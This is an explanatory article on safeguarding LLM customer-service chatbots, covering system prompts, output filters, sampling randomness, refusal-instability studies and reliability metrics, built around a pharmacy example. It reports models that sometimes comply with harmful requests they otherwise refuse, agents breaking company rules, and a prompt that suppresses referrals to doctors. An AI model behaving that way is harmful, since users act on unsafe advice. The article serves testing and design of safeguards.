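# Prompt engineering and output post-processing as safeguards in deployed LLM dialogue systems

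## Three kinds of dialogue system, and why one of them needs added safeguards

A dialogue system is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language over one or more exchanges. Banks, airlines, shops and government offices use them on their websites to answer questions that employees would otherwise handle. Many now run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that generate a reply piece by piece. The operator, the organisation that offers the system to the public, usually gets the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and adds two layers. One is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. The other is post-processing, which is anything done to a generated reply before the user sees it.

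Older kinds of dialogue system needed far less safeguarding. To see why, suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chat assistant that answers questions about opening hours, returns and non-prescription medicines. A customer types that she is taking paracetamol and asks whether she can also take a cold and flu powder. She needs a warning because many of these powders contain paracetamol, and someone who takes both can exceed the safe daily dose.

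### Where the reply comes from

A rule-based dialogue system follows a script or decision tree to choose among prewritten replies. The best-known early example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (2025) that ELIZA's rules tied a keyword in the user's sentence to a template, so "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you". When no keyword matched, the program sent a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

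*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the design that dominated commercial dialogue systems for over thirty years. It uses a frame, which is in effect a form with slots to fill in, such as city of departure, destination and date. The simplest systems ask a pre-written question for each empty slot, query a database once the form is full, and report the result in a hand-built sentence.

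A pharmacy assistant of this kind would have one slot for the medicine the customer is taking and another for the medicine she wants. A table would hold a warning for each pair, in a pharmacist's words. The operator would therefore have fixed every sentence in advance, except for the names inserted into it. If the customer asks about "that hot lemon stuff", the system may well fail to recognise the product and send an apology. That is irritating, but a pharmacist has read everything the assistant can send. A mistake in the table reaches every customer who asks about that pair until someone corrects the entry.

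A fine-tuned dialogue model is a language model whose weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, have been trained further on examples of the wanted dialogue. An operator who uses one gives up control over the exact words. Frame-based systems already used trained components. Jurafsky and Martin describe one that learns from labelled sentences to fill the slots, and another that learns from labelled dialogues to turn a bare instruction ("recommend", a restaurant's name, "French") into a sentence. The pharmacy could go further and train a whole model on several thousand conversations between customers and its pharmacists. The pharmacy would choose the examples, and the weights would not change after training. But nobody would have read the reply about the cold powder before the customer received it, so the pharmacy would be relying on that reply resembling the ones in the examples.

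A prompted general-purpose LLM also needs no training by the operator. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how such a model generates text in *Large Language Models*. The model takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In their example, after "So long and thanks for" the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. A developer makes the model useful in conversation by instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

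*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two steps for turning an LLM into a conversational system. The first is to add software that alternates the user's text with the model's, and the second is to write an opening prompt that sets the scene. According to the paper, a system built this way on a raw model is liable to produce toxic or unsafe content, so developers of commercial models train them further to suppress it. The pharmacy benefits from that general training, but the training doesn't cover the chain's returns policy or which powders it stocks.

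The operator of a prompted LLM chooses the model, some settings and the text of the system prompt. The prompt changes the model's context but not its weights. An instruction to warn customers about doubling up on paracetamol makes a warning more likely but does not guarantee one. In return, the assistant can handle phrases like "that hot lemon stuff", bad spelling and questions that nobody at the pharmacy foresaw. This flexibility is the reason to use an LLM.

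### The path of a message

In a deployed LLM system the customer's question travels roughly like this:

```
system prompt + conversation so far + new user message
                          |
                          v
             generation, token by token
                          |
                          v
        output check --- flagged ---> fallback reply
                          |
                        passed
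                          |
                          v
                  reply to the user
```

The output check, which many sources call an output guardrail, passes or flags the finished reply. The fallback reply is a fixed text, a small piece of rule-based dialogue at the end of a generative system. For the pharmacy, it might be "Please ask one of our pharmacists about this" with a telephone number.

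Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for a filter on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, describes a working version of this path. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find by severity. When the filter catches a complete reply, the operator's software normally receives no text, only a code giving the reason. Microsoft leaves it to the operator to decide what happens next, so there is nothing to show the customer unless the operator has written a fallback reply.

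If the filter is down or too slow, the reply goes through unchecked. The only sign is an error message in the accompanying data, so the operator's software has to look for it.

A polite but wrong "yes" to the paracetamol question fits none of the four categories. Microsoft offers an optional check on whether a reply agrees with source documents, but someone has to supply them. A general filter has no definition of a bad answer in a pharmacy, so the operator has to provide one.

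### Harmful replies and unstable systems

If the assistant answers the cold-powder question with "Yes, that's fine, just follow the packet", the reply is harmful, and equally so whether every customer receives it or only one.

Instability is a different fault, in which the same system gives a good reply one time and a bad one the next. Suppose a customer asks on Monday whether he can return an unopened box of hay fever tablets, and the assistant correctly replies that the chain takes no medicines back. On Tuesday another customer asks in the same words and is offered a refund within 30 days. The second answer endangers nobody and looks sensible on its own, but it shows that a successful test on Monday is weak evidence of how the system will behave on Tuesday.

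*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two faults separately in AI agents, which are LLM systems that carry out actions such as issuing refunds as well as talking. The consistency score comes from running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An assistant that always gives the dangerous answer about paracetamol is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure, so an operator cannot treat consistency as a substitute for safety.

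The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the breaches are. It is excluded from the overall reliability score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

The worst case for an operator is a harmful reply that appears only occasionally. Suppose the assistant has an independent 1 in 50 chance of giving a dangerous answer each time it is asked a certain question. A tester who asks the question ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. If a thousand customers then ask it, about twenty will get the dangerous answer.

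### DiagGPT: an early statement of the need

Cao (2024) stated early and plainly that both layers are needed, in a paper on the research prototype *DiagGPT*. Cao wanted an LLM to conduct consultations as a doctor or lawyer does, asking questions as well as answering them and steering towards a goal. Cao trained no models for this, and instead built DiagGPT from four modules, each an LLM with its own prompt. The implementation used OpenAI's GPT-4.

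In each round, the Topic Manager runs first. It receives the user's message, the chat history and the current list of topics, and selects one action from a fixed menu. Ordinary program code then carries out the action. Next, the Topic Enricher expands the current topic from a label into an instruction, using conversation history supplied by the Context Manager. Finally, the Chat Agent generates the reply, using a prompt that tells it to act as a medical expert.

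The topics sit in a stack, a pile in which only the top item is in play. For a medical consultation the system loads a checklist: basic information, chief complaint, duration of symptoms, severity of symptoms. Finishing a topic removes it and exposes the next one. A new topic goes on top, and a third action leaves the pile as it is. In one of Cao's demonstrations the patient breaks off to ask about COVID-19, and the system opens a topic for that question instead of marching on through the checklist. (Cao describes the order as first in, first out, but the mechanism takes the newest topic first.)

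The checklist is essentially a frame, but the system moves through it differently. The simplest frame-based systems follow a fixed rule and keep asking questions until the slots are full, whereas each move in DiagGPT depends on generated text. If a pharmacy version had "other medicines" on its checklist and the Topic Manager closed that topic too early, the Chat Agent could recommend the powder without crucial information about what else the user takes.

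Cao reports a similar weakness in the limitations passage, conceding that DiagGPT is "not as stable as some rule-based or fine-tuned dialogue models" and tracing the problem mainly to the Topic Manager. Every new setting needs detailed prompt adjustment. In other words, it needs a scenario prompt, which is a system prompt written and tested for one particular deployment. Because LLM output carries risk, Cao writes, "some post-processing of responses is also required". Cao had already set the temperature of every module to 0 to make the system steadier by reducing randomness in token choice.

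Cao's remark about stability is credible as an admission by the person who built the system, but no measurement supports it. Cao presents demonstration dialogues, in which another GPT-4 model generated the user's messages, and gives no scores because he considers the results hard to compare by quantitative metrics. No rule-based or fine-tuned system was run on the same dialogues. Cao does cite a finding by Hudeček and Dušek that LLMs did worse than specialised models at tracking the state of a dialogue, but that finding concerns accuracy more than stability.

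Cao expected stronger models to bring large improvements. The results of Rabanser and colleagues support this for rule-breaking, but much less for instability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and one of their two sets of tasks simulated customer service for an airline. The most recent leading models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. But it remained unpredictable across the whole range whether a model would succeed at the same task each time, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks, and an LLM judged the rule-breaking, so the figures apply only loosely to a pharmacy. Still, they give an operator little reason to expect that the next model will fix instability by itself.

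### Who answers for a bad reply

A programmer who uses an AI coding assistant can read the code before running it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a customer-service chatbot has no such check, since its output is the final action. The customer acts on what she reads, and the operator may have to pay for the consequences.

The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

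Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

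The sum is small, and the decision has limited authority. Business Law Today, a publication of the American Bar Association, notes that it did not come from a court but still reads it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In June 2026, a German court reasoned similarly when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026).

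*Moffatt* is weaker evidence about LLMs than its fame suggests, because Air Canada did not tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have been scripted. The tribunal's reasoning applies to any kind, since an operator owes reasonable care over what its chatbot tells customers. But the kind of system does affect how easily an operator can correct an error after a complaint. An Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. An operator can correct a rule-based system by rewriting a line, but a prompted LLM may repeat the error to the next customer even after the operator adds an instruction to the system prompt.

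## Why the same question can get different replies

Two customers can ask the same question about returning hay fever tablets and get opposite answers even when nothing is broken. The software that runs a language model normally picks each token partly at random. With this randomness switched off, the reply can still depend on how busy the server is.

### Drawing a token

The probabilities for the next token start out as raw scores, which a formula called softmax converts. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

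```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case from customer support in which the next token determines what the system does about a refund. The four candidates have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give these probabilities:

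| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

With the same model and the same message, this system would turn the customer down about once in fifty tries at a temperature of 1 and about once in thirteen at a temperature of 2.

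To draw a token, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, input, settings and numerical conditions, the reply is the same. Two customers who ask the same question can therefore get different replies if the software uses a different seed for each.

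One randomly sampled word can strongly affect the rest of a reply. If the reply to the paracetamol question happens to open with "Yes", the sentences that follow will probably support that answer.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that always taking the most probable token, as a model does at the lowest temperature, can make text repetitive. Some operators can no longer choose the temperature at all. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the operator sets.

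### Why temperature zero is not enough

The formula doesn't work for T = 0 because it would mean dividing by zero. At that setting, software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. No token is drawn at random, so the seed has no effect and the same input should give the same reply. In practice, the replies often still differ because of the way computers add numbers.

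A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A model's scores come from a great many such sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example of how order matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

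The order of additions changes mostly because the number of requests a server handles at once changes. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up each sum. A customer who writes at a busy hour may therefore get very slightly different scores from one who writes at night. The requests in a batch affect one another only through rounding, and no text passes between them. A popular explanation is that graphics processors run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, shows that this is mostly wrong for language models, since the same calculation repeated a thousand times on the same chip gives identical results.

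Most of these differences don't affect the reply. They matter when the two top tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains, because a change in the last digits can then put the other token ahead, and the rest of the reply continues from that token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 runs produced the same completion, but a job that had taken 26 seconds now took 42. An operator who rents a model can't make this change and depends on the provider to make it.

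The customer's question is also only part of what the model receives. Hydari and Iqbal list other things that can differ between two runs, including retrieved documents, stored memory, the model version and database query results. If the pharmacy's software adds the day's stock list to the prompt, the input changes between Monday and Tuesday, and no setting will make the replies match.

### How often refusals change

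Much of this variation affects only wording. It becomes a safety problem when it changes whether a model refuses a harmful request or fulfils it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often that happens by putting 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help with warnings, or compliance.

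Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. This commonly quoted range includes requests on which a model varied only between refusing and giving hedged, partial help. Models switched between refusing and complying on 17.8% of requests when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and on 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

Those figures also combine results from different temperatures. When only the seed changed, labels varied on 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Some of the variation at temperature 0 came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five character-for-character identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. An operator who uses a language model to check outputs should expect the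 same kind of error.

Replies varied mostly on requests where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. If a pharmacy assistant behaves similarly, its replies will be consistent when a customer asks about a plainly lethal dose but will vary when one asks whether a large man may take slightly more than the packet allows, which customers are more likely to ask.

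The percentages are weak evidence about current leading models. Kimi-K3, a leading Chinese model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest model Larsen tested, and Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently. The tests also used no system prompt, so they measured the developers' general training rather than the behavior of a deployed assistant with its own instructions. The need to ask more than once still applies. For one tested model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply at temperature 1.0 matched the majority of five replies only 90.3% of the time.

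### Asking a hundred times

Five replies at one temperature can show that a model's answers vary, but they will usually miss a rare failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from reliability engineering, where testers stress a component repeatedly to measure how often it breaks. In a calibration phase, Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at each temperature on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. Failures, which included harmful replies and missing refusals, made up 5.5% of replies at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

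Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero removed only about a quarter of the failures. A low temperature makes the model give its most probable reply more consistently, and for some prompts that reply is harmful.

The main phase tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. Broadwater began as many benchmarks do, with a few replies per prompt at temperature zero. After three replies, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had shown no failure. Broadwater then collected 100 replies per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. These larger samples included failures on prompts that had shown none in the short test, and models with similar scores on that test differed by as much as a factor of two.

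Broadwater concludes that short tests underestimate risk. This is right for individual prompts, but not always for averages. If replies are independent, three replies to each of several hundred prompts give an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. However, three replies will usually miss a fault in a prompt that fails only occasionally. A prompt that fails once in 30 replies has a 90% chance of passing a three-reply test and about a 3% chance of passing a 100-reply test. Operators need to find these prompts because the overall failure rate doesn't show which instruction to rewrite.

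### pass^k: counting only unbroken success

A measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") distinguishes a system that is right every time from one that is right most of the time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents. In the test, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair. The agent has to follow a written company policy and use software tools to change the order. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information.

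pass^k is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

```
C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a task succeeds in three of four runs and k is 2. The four runs form six pairs, and in three of those pairs both runs succeeded, so the estimate is 0.5. Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits code, where a test can pick out the attempt that works. A pharmacy customer gets one attempt and acts on it.

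An average can hide the difference completely. Imagine two assistants that each handle ten kinds of question, and that both succeed 90% of the time:

- The wavering assistant gets every kind of question right nine times in ten. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.
- The assistant with a blind spot always gets nine kinds right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its pass^8 is 0.9.

An assistant that always gets the same question wrong is much easier to deal with than one whose errors vary. Asking all ten questions once reveals the problem, and the operator can send that question straight to a pharmacist. When the errors vary, the operator has no single question to redirect, because any of them may go wrong on any day.

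When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run but only about 25% in all eight of eight runs. Models have improved a great deal since. *GRADUS* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the successor, τ²-bench. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in business software. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used the most repetitions, running 507 tasks 20 times each, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims.

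| Test | Model | Average success on one run | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, in *GRADUS* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% (3 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |

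The last two rows resemble the two imaginary assistants. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other on average, but GPT-6 Astra completed nearly half the tasks every time, while Kimi-K3 did so for fewer than a fifth. Of the 507 tasks, Claude Opus 5 always completed 241, never completed 106, and completed 160 in some runs but not others. An operator would therefore have learned little from a single test of nearly a third of the tasks.

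These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an assistant that only answers questions. Li and colleagues attributed 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures to its use of software tools, such as not recovering from a failed lookup, and the pharmacy assistant has no orders to change. The simulated customer's wording can also vary between runs in such tests, so not all of the variation comes from the agent.

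Leading models can also be much more consistent than the table suggests. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of dependent software calls, their scores were only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five runs had to succeed than on the average run. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, the drop was 26.3 points. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that small models were often as consistent as large ones. The two results come from different tasks and measures. An operator can't tell how consistent a model will be from its size, and needs to run their own questions through it repeatedly to find out.

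Consistency is also of limited use when the average success rate is low. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026. It adds a banking test in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when the testers gave it the right documents. A later update from Sierra implies that the best score had risen to about 37%.

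### From one reply to thousands

A public chat service sends far more replies than any of these tests. If each reply independently has a probability p of being bad, the probability of at least one bad reply among n is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

For a single task, (1 − p)ⁿ is pass^n, the chance that nothing goes wrong n times in a row. If one reply in 1,000 is bad on average, the chance of at least one bad reply in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 5,000 replies, it is above 99%. An operator who wants no more than a 5% chance of any bad reply in 1,000 needs a rate of about one in 20,000.

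By the same formula, if one reply in 1,000 is bad, a tester has to read about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. An output check can lower p, but it also makes errors.

The assumption of independence does not always hold. It fits the wavering assistant well, but it fits the assistant with a blind spot only if customers ask a random mixture of questions. If the blind spot concerns cold powders, the pharmacy may see no trouble all summer and then send the same wrong answer to hundreds of people in the first cold week of November. Long conversations also break the assumption, because a model may follow its instructions less reliably as the text grows, making later replies riskier than earlier ones.

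### Leaving less to the model

An operator who can't remove the variation can still reduce the number of decisions it affects. The clearest measurement of this comes from contract review, not from a dialogue system. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested methods for checking whether confidentiality agreements complied with a company's negotiating policy. Applying 95 policy guidelines to five real contracts gave 475 decisions, and the company's legal staff supplied or verified the correct answers. Each method was run ten times with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

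The simplest method gave the model the guideline and the contract and asked for a verdict. It averaged 76.1% accuracy per run, but only 69.1% of the decisions were right on all ten runs. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered these figures slightly, to 75.5% and 66.6%.

In PolicyGuard, the authors' own system, a language model first turns each guideline into a logical rule and a set of narrow true-or-false questions. For a rule about information disclosed orally, one question is whether the contract requires written confirmation within ten days. For each new contract, the model answers only those questions, and an ordinary program applies the rule to the answers. The model can still misread a clause, but it no longer decides what follows from it. Average accuracy was 93.4%, and the system got 92.1% of cases right on all ten runs.

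Malik and colleagues also tried putting a clearer version of each rule into the prompt while leaving the verdict to the model. This raised average accuracy substantially, to 84.4%, but improved consistency much less. The score still fell by 5.1 points when all ten runs had to be right, compared with 7.0 points with the original wording.

Most of the clauses in this comparison complied with the policy, so accuracy makes every method look better than it is. A program that always answered "compliant" would score 86.5% and never vary, but it would find no violations. The F1 score for non-compliant clauses is better evidence for PolicyGuard, because it falls both when a system misses violations and when it raises false alarms. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, and the simplest method scored 42.2. These results all come from one company's policy and five contracts.

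The pharmacy could split up the paracetamol question in the same way. The model would only identify which products the customer had named, and a table of ingredients would determine whether she gets a warning. The model might still recognise "that hot lemon stuff" on one occasion and miss it on another, but once it had identified two products containing paracetamol, the table would give the same result every time.

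## Writing a prompt for one deployment, and what it changes

A table of ingredients can determine which warning a customer gets, but the model still has to work out what she is asking, word the reply and judge when to send her to a pharmacist. An operator influences how it does this mainly through the scenario prompt.

### What a scenario prompt contains

Real examples are easy to find because Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses on claude.ai, its own chat website. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, points out that the company also keeps earlier versions online, so anyone can see what changed. Those prompts are thousands of words long because they have to serve every kind of conversation. The pharmacy could start with something much shorter:

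```
ROLE
You answer customers' questions on the website of a pharmacy chain.
You are not a pharmacist.

SCOPE
Answer questions about opening hours, returns and non-prescription
medicines. Say politely that you can't help with anything else.

PROHIBITED
Do not diagnose illnesses.
Do not suggest a dose above the one on the packet.
Do not offer refunds on medicines. The chain takes no medicines back.

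RISKY TOPICS
If a customer asks whether she can take two medicines together and
both contain paracetamol, tell her not to take both.

HANDOVER
Give the pharmacists' telephone number if the customer is pregnant,
takes prescription medicine or is asking about a child.
If someone may have taken too much of a medicine, tell them to get
emergency medical help now, even if they feel well.

FORMAT
Use plain sentences and no more than 100 words. Put warnings first.
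```

The role and scope limit the assistant to subjects on which the pharmacy can vouch for its answers. Anthropic sets a similar limit in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which instructs the model to say that it doesn't know what a subscription costs and to give the address of a support page (*System Prompts*, 2026). Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to this kind of question, about the company's own terms.

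A bare prohibition on a risky topic can do harm. If the pharmacy banned all talk of overdoses, the assistant might turn away the customer who most needs an answer. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026; page in German, prompt in English) avoids this in its rule on illegal drugs. The model has to decline requests for doses or combinations, but it should still explain dangerous interactions, the signs of an overdose and when to get help.

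The closest real counterpart to the pharmacy's prompt is a set of rules on non-prescription medicines for children in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that also gives the prompt in English. If the parent has given neither the child's age nor weight, the model must ask for both. If it can search the web, it looks up the product's label, checks it against an official copy and reports the dose printed there. If it can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory and instead refers the parent to the dosing chart on the packet, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. These rules keep the model from relying on recall, which can produce a plausible but wrong dose.

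A handover rule works only if its contact details are correct. Anthropic names a specific eating-disorder helpline in its prompts because another well-known one has closed permanently. Someone at the pharmacy would likewise have to check that the telephone number still works.

Operators who build on a Claude model don't get any of these rules. Their software sends text to the model through the API, and Anthropic states that updates to the claude.ai prompt do not apply to the API. The pharmacy would have to write its own rule on children's medicines even if it used the same model.

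### How the prompt affects a reply

The model reads the system prompt along with the conversation, so changing the prompt changes the scores that go into the softmax formula, and therefore the probability of each possible next token. Suppose that without a relevant rule the model has a 20% chance of opening its answer to the paracetamol question with "Yes". At a temperature of 1, a rule that lowers the score of "Yes" by 3 relative to every other token multiplies the odds of "Yes" by e⁻³, or about 0.05. The chance falls to about 1.2%, so about 12 out of 1,000 customers would still get a reply that starts with "Yes".

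Stronger wording may lower the score further, but the formula never gives a token a probability of zero. Some software discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, but it does so whether they are dangerous or harmless. Nothing in the model compares the finished reply with the prompt, so an operator that wants to stop replies that break a rule has to add an output check.

The same prompt precedes every customer question, so a sentence written to fix the answer about cold powders can also change the answer about returns. An operator therefore has to repeat all its tests after changing a single rule.

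### Revising the prompt

The pharmacy can improve its draft prompt through repeated testing. Testers ask the assistant each question in a fixed set several times, and a pharmacist marks the replies. Someone then adds or rewords a rule to address the failures, and the testers run the whole set again to look for new failures.

Two failures might turn up in the first round. One customer asks about "that hot lemon stuff", and the assistant approves it without knowing which product she means. Another mentions in his first message that he is taking paracetamol, then asks three messages later what would help a blocked nose, and the assistant recommends a powder that contains paracetamol. The draft rule covers neither case, because it applies only when a customer asks about taking two medicines together and the assistant can tell what is in them. The pharmacy rewrites it:

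```
RISKY TOPICS (revised)
Many cold and flu products contain paracetamol. Before you suggest or
approve one, find out what else the customer is taking, including
anything she mentioned earlier. If you can't tell which product she
means, ask for the name on the packet. If both products contain
paracetamol, begin your reply by telling her not to take both.
```

When the testers rerun the set, both customers get the right answer. But a third, who only wants to know whether a shop has the powder in stock, now has to list her medicines first. The testers would have missed this if they had repeated only the two failed questions. In the next round, the pharmacy could restrict the rule to customers who ask what to take or whether something is safe. Anthropic's rules on children's medicines begin with a similar restriction. They apply only when the person says explicitly that the medicine is for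 a child, and they don't apply to health professionals asking for work.

Because replies vary, an apparent improvement can be luck. Suppose a question fails in 6 of 20 runs before a rule is added and 2 of 20 after. If the eight failures were spread at random over the 40 runs, a drop at least that large would occur about one time in eight. The pharmacy also needs some test questions that the person writing the rules never sees, or the prompt may fit the test set and little else. Adding a rule for every failure has a drawback too, because a model follows a long list of rules less reliably than a short one.

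Anthropic went through a cycle like this before it launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. According to the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations about self-harm and found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can relieve or regulate difficult emotions. The same replies discouraged self-harm and directed the person to human support, but the company considered the statements undesirable in any context. It added a sentence to the claude.ai prompt instructing the model not to tell people that self-harm works or helps them, even if they say so themselves.

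Anthropic says this "partially mitigated" the weaknesses. It gives no scores for the prompt with and without that sentence, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

*What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) uses the term "hot fix" for another rule in the same prompt, one against words such as "honestly". The article suggests that the habit was either hard to train out or noticed too late. The self-harm sentence looks like a hot fix too. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a company that uses Fable 5.1 through the API gets the old behaviour unless it writes a similar rule. Anthropic encourages such companies to apply comparable safeguards. For the previous model, Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

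A rule that suits one model may be wrong for the next. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 to avoid asking safety assessment questions if it suspected a mental health crisis. Fable 5.1's prompt lacks that rule, and its system card lists as an improvement that the model more often asks people directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts. Similarly, Claude Opus 5's prompt of 9 November omits the sentence written for Fable 5.1 two months earlier. An operator who switches models should therefore retest the old rules before relying on them.

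### How tuning can remove a protection

A prompt can also make a system less safe than the model on its own. Cao's consultation system, DiagGPT, is an example. The prompt for its Chat Agent, the module that talks to the user, includes the instruction "Never suggest consulting with other professional experts!" Cao repeats the ban in slightly different words at the end of the prompt, between the user's message and the reply.

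In a medical consultation, this removes the advice to see a doctor, which is perhaps the most useful thing a chatbot can offer when a question is beyond its ability. Cao doesn't explain the instruction, but he probably wanted users to feel that they were talking to a real doctor, and repeated advice to see one would weaken that impression. GPT-4 presumably tended to give this advice, since otherwise the instruction would have been unnecessary.

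The prompt was also a template. Cao filled in the setting and task for each use, and his 20 test scenarios included a clinic, a restaurant, a bakery and a zoo. A ban on recommending other experts does no harm when someone is ordering food, but in the clinic it could stop the system from sending a seriously ill person for treatment.

Cao's tests could not have shown whether the ban led to dangerous replies. Besides the demonstration dialogues, one version of his paper contains a scored comparison between DiagGPT and ChatGPT, judged by people and a language model. They counted how many checklist items each system completed, whether it reached the goal and how many rounds it needed. The criteria for a good reply included relevance, efficiency and detail, but none of them rewarded a referral or penalised a missing one. ChatGPT's prompt contained nearly the same ban, so the comparison couldn't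 show the effect of leaving it out. Cao also states that the medical dialogues demonstrate only how the system manages topics, not the quality of its medical answers.

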